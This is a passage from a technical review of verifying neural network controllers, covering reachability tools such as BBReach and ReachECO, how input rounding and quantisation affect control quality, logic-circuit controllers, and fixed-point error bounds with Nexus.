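Tian and colleagues' tool, BBReach, avoids the network's share of the error. They add a layer in front of the network that replaces each input x with the two ends of the cell it falls into:

lower end = L + ⌊(x − L) / d⌋ · d

upper end = lower end + d

where L is the lowest possible value, d is the cell width, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With L = 0 and d = 0.1, an input of 0.35 becomes the pair 0.3 and 0.4. Every state in a cell therefore gives the network the same inputs and leads to the same action. The layer is in place during training, so the network learns to work with it.

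A reachability tool can now treat the network as a table with one action per cell. For each time step, BBReach does the following:

1. It cuts the current boxes of states along the cell boundaries.
2. It runs the network once for each piece to get the action.
3. It computes a box that contains every state the plant can reach from that piece with that action.
4. It merges neighbouring boxes so that their number does not explode.

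Only the third and fourth steps add unreachable states. In the third step, BBReach describes the plant's motion with a polynomial plus an error interval. For example, if a plant has ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = a, the action a is 0.5, and the starting box has x₁ from 0.15 to 0.2 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.3, then after 0.1 seconds the new box has x₁ from 0.172 to 0.232 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.35. The fourth step, merging, replaces several boxes with the smallest box that contains them all, including any gaps between them.

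Tian and colleagues prove that the result contains every reachable state, including those between time steps, whereas Bak and Tran check only once a second. Tian and colleagues' method also works for nonlinear plants, but a failed proof is inconclusive.

As with enumeration, the analysis has to use the same rounding as the deployed code. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 / 0.1 comes out just below 3, so the layer puts an input of 0.3 in the cell from 0.2 to 0.3.

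Tian and colleagues tested seven control tasks with four networks each. BBReach verified all 28 cases, Polar verified 24, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11. Verisig does not support ReLU networks, which ruled out half of the cases. The comparison is imperfect because BBReach analysed networks with the extra layer and the other tools analysed networks without it, though the two kinds of network earned similar rewards in training.

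Network size had little effect on BBReach's running time. On a cruise-control task, it took 15.4 seconds on one core for a network with three layers of 20 neurons and 15.2 seconds for one with four layers of 100. Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds, and Verisig's from 113 to 2,617. BBReach spent most of its time analysing the plant, and finer cells made it slower.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

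When a proof fails, changing the last action before the collision may be too late to prevent it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which braking can reduce the closing speed between two cars by 100 m/s every second, about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. At a closing speed of w m/s, the car behind needs w² / 200 metres to avoid a collision. If it is 9 m away and closing at 40 m/s, it needs 8 m, so it can still brake in time. But if the controller coasts for one step of 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 5 m, which is too short for even full braking to prevent a collision.

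States like this form the losing set, from which no sequence of available actions avoids an unsafe state. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, repairs a controller while learning parts of this set. It works on controllers with one action per cell, here small logic circuits with rounded inputs.

ReachECO first runs a forward analysis like BBReach's. When a box of states can reach an unsafe or losing state, it looks for other actions that would keep the box safe. If there are none, it goes back one time step and looks for actions there that stay safe for one step longer, repeating this as far back as the start if necessary. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver finds one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, with priority given to small changes. ReachECO then resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step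 that the changes affect.

The analysis can establish safety for all time, not just for a fixed number of steps, because if every state reachable after one more step already lies in the current set, later steps cannot add new states. If ReachECO finds no repair that works from the start, it returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that it finds a repair if one exists among the actions it tries, provided that the repair passes the check against its approximate model of the plant and the constraint solver does not time out.

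They tested the method on five cruise-control circuits. In 1,000 simulated runs of each circuit, 12 to 33 per cent ended in a collision. ReachECO repaired all five circuits and proved them safe for all time. The table gives the average combined time for verification and repair, for starting distances of up to 30 or 100 m.

| What ReachECO knows about the losing set | Up to 30 m | Up to 100 m |
|---|---|---|
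| Only the collisions themselves, and it learns nothing more | 163 s | – |
| Only the collisions, but it learns more as it goes | 29 s | – |
| A partial losing set, computed beforehand | 11 s | – |
| Only the collisions, but it learns more and tries only full braking | 5 s | 19 s |
| The whole losing set | 3 s | 2 s |

Knowing the whole losing set makes repair fast because it then needs to look only one step ahead. Without that set, starting distances of up to 100 m require looking at least 11 steps ahead, which is infeasible with the 11 alternative actions that ReachECO otherwise tries. ReachECO handles this case by trying only full braking, which is a good guess for a car but may have no equivalent in another system.

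When the whole losing set was known, ReachECO's repairs changed the controller's output in about 8 per cent of states. When the same circuits were instead retrained on their failures until they passed verification, the output changed in about 97 per cent of states.

A proof of this kind also depends on where the system starts. In a spacecraft-docking task, ReachECO certified one of three circuits without changing it. The same circuit broke the safety rule in 4.4 per cent of simulations that started from a circle 130 m from the dock, outside the certified starting region.

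The third task, Car2D, is to drive a car past two obstacles. The original controller did nothing unsafe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. ReachECO took 42 seconds to produce a controller that passed. It changed 39 of the 40,000 cells, including some that the simulated runs almost never visited.

Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller was unsafe. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with failures in up to about 0.3 per cent of encounters, so the simulations may have missed a rare failure. Over-approximation could instead have caused the violation. Their implementation accounts for floating-point errors, but it encloses the car's possible states in boxes, which can combine a position from one path with a heading from another. Simulating the original controller from starting states that lead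 towards the 39 cells would prove it unsafe if a run hit an obstacle. If none did, the question would remain open.

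## What rounding the inputs does to the quality of control

Enumeration proves properties of the rounded controller, so a sceptic can object that the designer changed the controller just to make it verifiable. If rounding makes the controller worse, the machine will perform less well than before, even though the proof is exact.

The objection to rounding applies when a designer rounds the inputs to a network that would otherwise get finer readings, as Jia and Rinard do, or cuts 12-bit readings to 6 bits so that the enumeration finishes in time. A controller that already uses a sensor's digitised readings directly is unaffected, because enumerating those readings does not change its inputs.

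### A cart that should stay at zero

Suppose a controller should keep a cart at position 0. Once a second, it reads the cart's position x in metres and moves the cart by −0.5x. If the cart starts at 1.42 m, it goes to 0.71 m, then 0.355 m, and so on towards 0.

If the software first rounds the reading to whole metres, the controller receives 1 at 1.42 m and moves the cart to 0.92 m. It receives 1 again and moves the cart to 0.42 m. There it receives 0, so the cart stays 42 cm from its target. The controller can no longer correct errors smaller than half a rounding step, because they round to 0.

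The command also jumps at the border between two cells. At 0.49 m the rounded controller does nothing, and at 0.51 m it moves the cart by half a metre. The original controller's commands at these two positions differ by 1 cm. If wind pushes the cart by 0.2 m every second, this jump makes the controller switch back and forth:

| Second | Position | Rounded reading | Correction | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
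| 0 | 0.42 m | 0 | 0 | +0.2 m |
| 1 | 0.62 m | 1 | −0.5 m | +0.2 m |
| 2 | 0.32 m | 0 | 0 | +0.2 m |
| 3 | 0.52 m | 1 | −0.5 m | +0.2 m |
| 4 | 0.22 m | 0 | 0 | +0.2 m |
| 5 | 0.42 m | 0 | 0 | +0.2 m |

The pattern repeats every five seconds. The original controller would settle at 0.4 m with a constant correction of 0.2 m per second. The rounded controller makes the same correction on average and keeps the cart near the same place, but its motor keeps starting and stopping. Rounding to half metres would halve both the jump and the largest error that goes uncorrected, but would double the number of values to check.

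ACAS Xu has only five advisories, so its output jumps even without rounding, but rounding changes where it jumps. Suppose a network advises a turn at 11,000 ft but not at 13,000 ft, and no grid point lies between them. The rounded controller switches at 12,000 ft, while the original may switch anywhere between those distances, so the turn can come up to 1,000 ft too early or too late. For two aircraft flying towards each other at 200 ft/s each, that is 2.5 seconds. Switching back and forth between advisories is less of a danger here, because the previous advisory selects the network and the training table penalises changes of direction.

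### What the collision avoidance simulations compared

Jia and Rinard relied on simulations by Julian and colleagues instead of running their own. These compared tables that used the nearest entry with networks that received unrounded states. The first comparison tested the single large network over 1.5 million encounters. The second tested the final set of small networks against a revised table over 10 million encounters.

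| Measure | First table | Large network | Revised table | Small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 53.1% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Encounters with a reversed turn | 0.74% | 0.69% | 2.70% | 3.14% |
| Encounters with an interrupted alert | – | – | 9.69% | 8.01% |

Looking up the nearest entry gives effective advisories, as Jia and Rinard say. But the work of Julian and colleagues also gives some support to the objection, because they conclude that the network interpolates better than the table. In one encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision.

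The difference is small, though. The large network had 18 per cent fewer near collisions than its table, but the small networks had only 1 per cent fewer than theirs, which could easily be chance. An earlier version of the small networks had 25 per cent more near collisions than the revised table, even though it also used unrounded inputs. In these tests, how the designers trained the networks mattered more than whether the system rounded its inputs.

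The simulations do not include the controller that Jia and Rinard verify, and they use a different grid. A network with rounded inputs has the table's coarse steps as well as its own mistakes. Jia and Rinard's small network disagrees with its table at about 3 per cent of grid points, and each mistake applies to every reading that is rounded to that grid point.

Policy accuracy, the share of table entries where the network's advisory matches the table's, cannot show how much rounding worsens control. Jia and Rinard measured it only at grid points, where the rounded and unrounded networks give the same output, so erratic outputs between grid points would not change it. It also counts every grid point equally, although aircraft reach some states far more often than others.

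One argument for rounding is that the training data contained only grid points, so an unrounded network spends nearly all its time on inputs it never saw in training. The simulations suggest that it usually handles these inputs well. A team could compare the rounded and unrounded controllers by running both through the same encounters with the same sensor noise.

Unlike a simpler controller, ACAS Xu also softens the effect of rounding. Its sensors are imperfect, so a filter produces several possible states with weights, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. Near a rounding boundary, these states can round to different grid points, so the average changes more gradually than the score of a single rounded state.

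The averaging matters for verification too. Suppose two equally likely states round to different grid points, and higher scores are better:

| | Left | Clear of conflict | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid point | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second grid point | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The system issues clear of conflict, although this is the best advisory at neither point. A sweep could therefore prove that clear of conflict is never the network's best advisory at the grid points in some region, and the system could still issue it there. A property that requires one particular advisory, such as property 9, does carry over, because an advisory that is best at every grid point also has the best weighted average. This holds if the sweep covers every grid point the states can round to and no weight is negative.

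### Robots trained with the rounding in place

A designer can also add the rounding before training, so that the network learns to work with it. Kresse and Lampert used this method, called quantisation-aware training, for their five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They rounded the inputs, the weights, the values between layers and the output. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. The software therefore rounds when it computes an action but ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust the weights.

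Ten networks were trained for each setting and scored by their return, the total reward in a run. A low-bit network counted as equal to a 32-bit one if its average return was within one standard deviation of the 32-bit average. By this standard, 2 or 3 bits inside the network were enough for every robot.

The standard is lenient. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2026) reports the median returns of the same networks and of a newer kind of controller made of logic circuits.

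| Robot | Neurons per hidden layer | Bits inside | Bits per input | Return, 32-bit | Return, low-bit | Return, logic circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 3 | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

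The low-bit median is lower for every robot, by 3 per cent for Humanoid and by about a third for Hopper. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the low-bit networks are also smaller for every robot except HalfCheetah, so input rounding is not the only possible cause of the difference.

Kresse and Lampert varied the precision of one part of the network at a time and kept the rest at 8 bits. Where low precision reduced the return, rounding the inputs usually did the most harm. They suggest this is because coarse inputs make similar sensor states indistinguishable, and later layers cannot recover the lost detail. Inside the network, many neurons carry overlapping information, so an error in one matters less. The output needed the least precision, and rounding it seemed to matter only at 2 bits.

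This is a problem for enumeration, because the bits that matter most for control are also the ones that multiply the number of runs. The conflict is clearest in HalfCheetah, where the return started to fall at 5 bits.

Rounding can also help when sensors are noisy. Kresse and Lampert added random noise to the inputs, with a standard deviation of up to half of each input's normal variation, and the low-bit networks did at least as well as the 32-bit ones. Small noise often has no effect because the reading stays in the same cell. Near a border, noise can move the reading into another cell, and Kresse and Lampert suspect that training therefore favours networks that act similarly in neighbouring cells. A network whose inputs are rounded only after training could not have learned this.

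Even the slowest low-bit controller takes only 243 microseconds per action, and the inner control loop of a quadcopter can allow a few milliseconds. The only remaining floating-point step divides each reading by a scale factor and rounds it to an integer. Two machines may round a reading near the border between two cells differently, but a full sweep of the quantised inputs covers both cells.

These results come from simulation and measure average reward, so they do not show how often a robot falls or hits something. Little evidence comes from real machines. Kresse and Lampert cite a test on a real inverted pendulum in which 4-bit weights largely preserved performance and 3-bit weights did not, but that test concerned weights, not inputs.

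### Controllers that are logic circuits

The logic circuits in the last column of the table contain no multiplications. Training produces a circuit of small lookup tables that maps bits to bits, which Kresse and Lampert call a differentiable weightless controller. It works in three steps:

1. The controller compares each input with 63 thresholds and outputs a 1 for every threshold that the input reaches. With only three thresholds, at −1, 0 and 1, an input of 0.4 would become 1, 1, 0. The thresholds are closer together near the input's average value, where most readings fall.

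2. The bits pass through two layers of about 1,024 lookup tables each. Each table takes six bits from the layer before and stores an output bit for each of their 64 combinations. Training decides both what the tables contain and which bits they take.

3. The tables in the last layer form one group for each motor. The circuit counts the ones in a group and looks up the motor command for that count. A group of 100 tables can therefore produce up to 101 different commands.

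The circuits match the 32-bit networks on four of the five robots. The fifth, HalfCheetah, still runs, but more slowly. A much larger circuit for HalfCheetah, with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input, reached a median return of over 10,300, close to the low-bit network's. Kresse and Lampert think that the smaller circuit lacked capacity and that coarse motor commands were probably not the cause.

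The standard circuits take two or three clock cycles, or 20 to 30 nanoseconds, and about 2 nanojoules to compute each action. They can start a new calculation in every cycle, so one chip computes 100 million actions per second, but training took up to 7.7 times as long as for an ordinary network.

The circuits can also skip the floating-point step at the input. Suppose an input has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the sensor measures in units of 0.01. A threshold one standard deviation above the average is then 0.7, or 70 units, so the chip only has to check whether the sensor's integer is at least 70. Kresse and Lampert tested this with simulated 12-bit and 16-bit sensors and circuits of 256 tables per layer. The median return fell by at most 7 per cent.

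This makes verification simpler, because the circuit's tables are already a logical formula and nobody has to translate the network's arithmetic into one. A solver can check the same tables that the chip contains, as long as the formula also includes the integer thresholds and the motor commands. This check still assumes that the design software and the chip implement the tables correctly. Kresse and Lampert did not verify these controllers, but ReachECO repaired and verified small logic circuits for cruise control.

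Enumeration is still infeasible for most of these robots, because 63 thresholds give about as many levels as a 6-bit input. But an input that connects to no table cannot affect the output, so a sweep can hold it at any fixed value and remain exact. In the Humanoid circuits, on average only 275 of the 376 inputs connect to any table. The sweep can also treat two neighbouring levels as one if no table uses the threshold between them.

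### Keeping fine inputs and bounding the error instead

A designer who cannot accept coarse inputs can keep the proof about real numbers and ensure that the code stays close to the real-valued controller. Harikishan's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (2024) and the journal article *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* (2024) both describe a tool for this, called Nexus.

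Nexus first runs a forward reachability analysis with the real-valued network. At every step it widens the range of possible control outputs by ±ε, where ε is the largest error the code may make. If the system is safe despite this error, Nexus records the range each network input took during the analysis. It then searches for a fixed-point program whose output stays within ε of the real-valued network's everywhere in those ranges, giving each variable only as many bits as it needs.

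One example is an inverted pendulum with four state variables, which must all stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second. The network has ten hidden neurons and acts every 0.05 seconds, so the analysis covers 20 time steps. With ε = 0.00001, Nexus proved the system safe and generated code that uses 27 to 33 bits per number. The four inputs have 33 bits each, which gives far too many combinations to enumerate. The quantisation steps are so small that rounding should hardly affect control.

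The choice of ε is a compromise. A larger value leaves the code more room for error but makes the proof harder. Harikishan tested 12 problems with two values:

| | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 7 | 8 |
| Proved safe and code generated | 5 | 7 |

The additional proof at the smaller value is for a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The smaller value also produced code for one more cruise controller, but in that case the two tests used different bit settings too.

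In principle, this approach suits systems with many inputs, because the work does not multiply with each added input as it does in enumeration. The experiments do not show this yet. The airplane problem has 12 network inputs, which at 8 bits each would give 2⁹⁶ combinations, but Nexus did not prove it safe. The systems it did prove safe have two to five network inputs, and in the cruise-control problems two of the five are constants. In these tests, the clear advantage of Nexus over enumeration is that it can handle inputs at a finer resolution.

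The code also needs enough digits before the point, since a small rounding error is no help if a number overflows. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) reports an experiment with a digit classifier in which overflowing values wrapped around to the other end of the range. With ordinary quantisation-aware training, accuracy was close to chance at every tested width from 6 to 16 bits. The input ranges from the reachability analysis help Nexus avoid overflow by limiting how large the numbers in the network can get.

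Nexus's proofs cover only a fixed time, such as one second for the pendulum. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the idea to unlimited time and to sensor and motor errors. It shows that some control strategies are safe only with perfect arithmetic. Its example is a robot that can drive towards an obstacle or stop, but cannot reverse. If the robot is p metres from the obstacle and drives at speed v for the next T seconds, it is safe as long as p − T·v is at least 0.

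Now suppose the actual speed can be 0.001 m/s higher than the chosen speed. A robot that tries to stop one metre before the obstacle may still creep forward by a millimetre every second and touch the obstacle after 1,000 seconds. Stopping earlier only delays the collision. The strategy becomes safe if the robot can reverse and always chooses its speed v so that p − T·(v + δ) is at least 0, where δ is the largest possible error in speed. Teuber and colleagues found a similar weakness in an existing cruise-control strategy. They changed it and proved the system safe with bounded errors.

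Proofs of this kind could also answer the objection to input rounding. Rounding with step s changes a reading by at most s/2, so it is a kind of sensor error. A controller proved safe with sensor errors of that size is also safe with rounded inputs. With bearing steps of 9 degrees, the proof would have to allow for errors of 4.5 degrees on top of the sensor's own errors.
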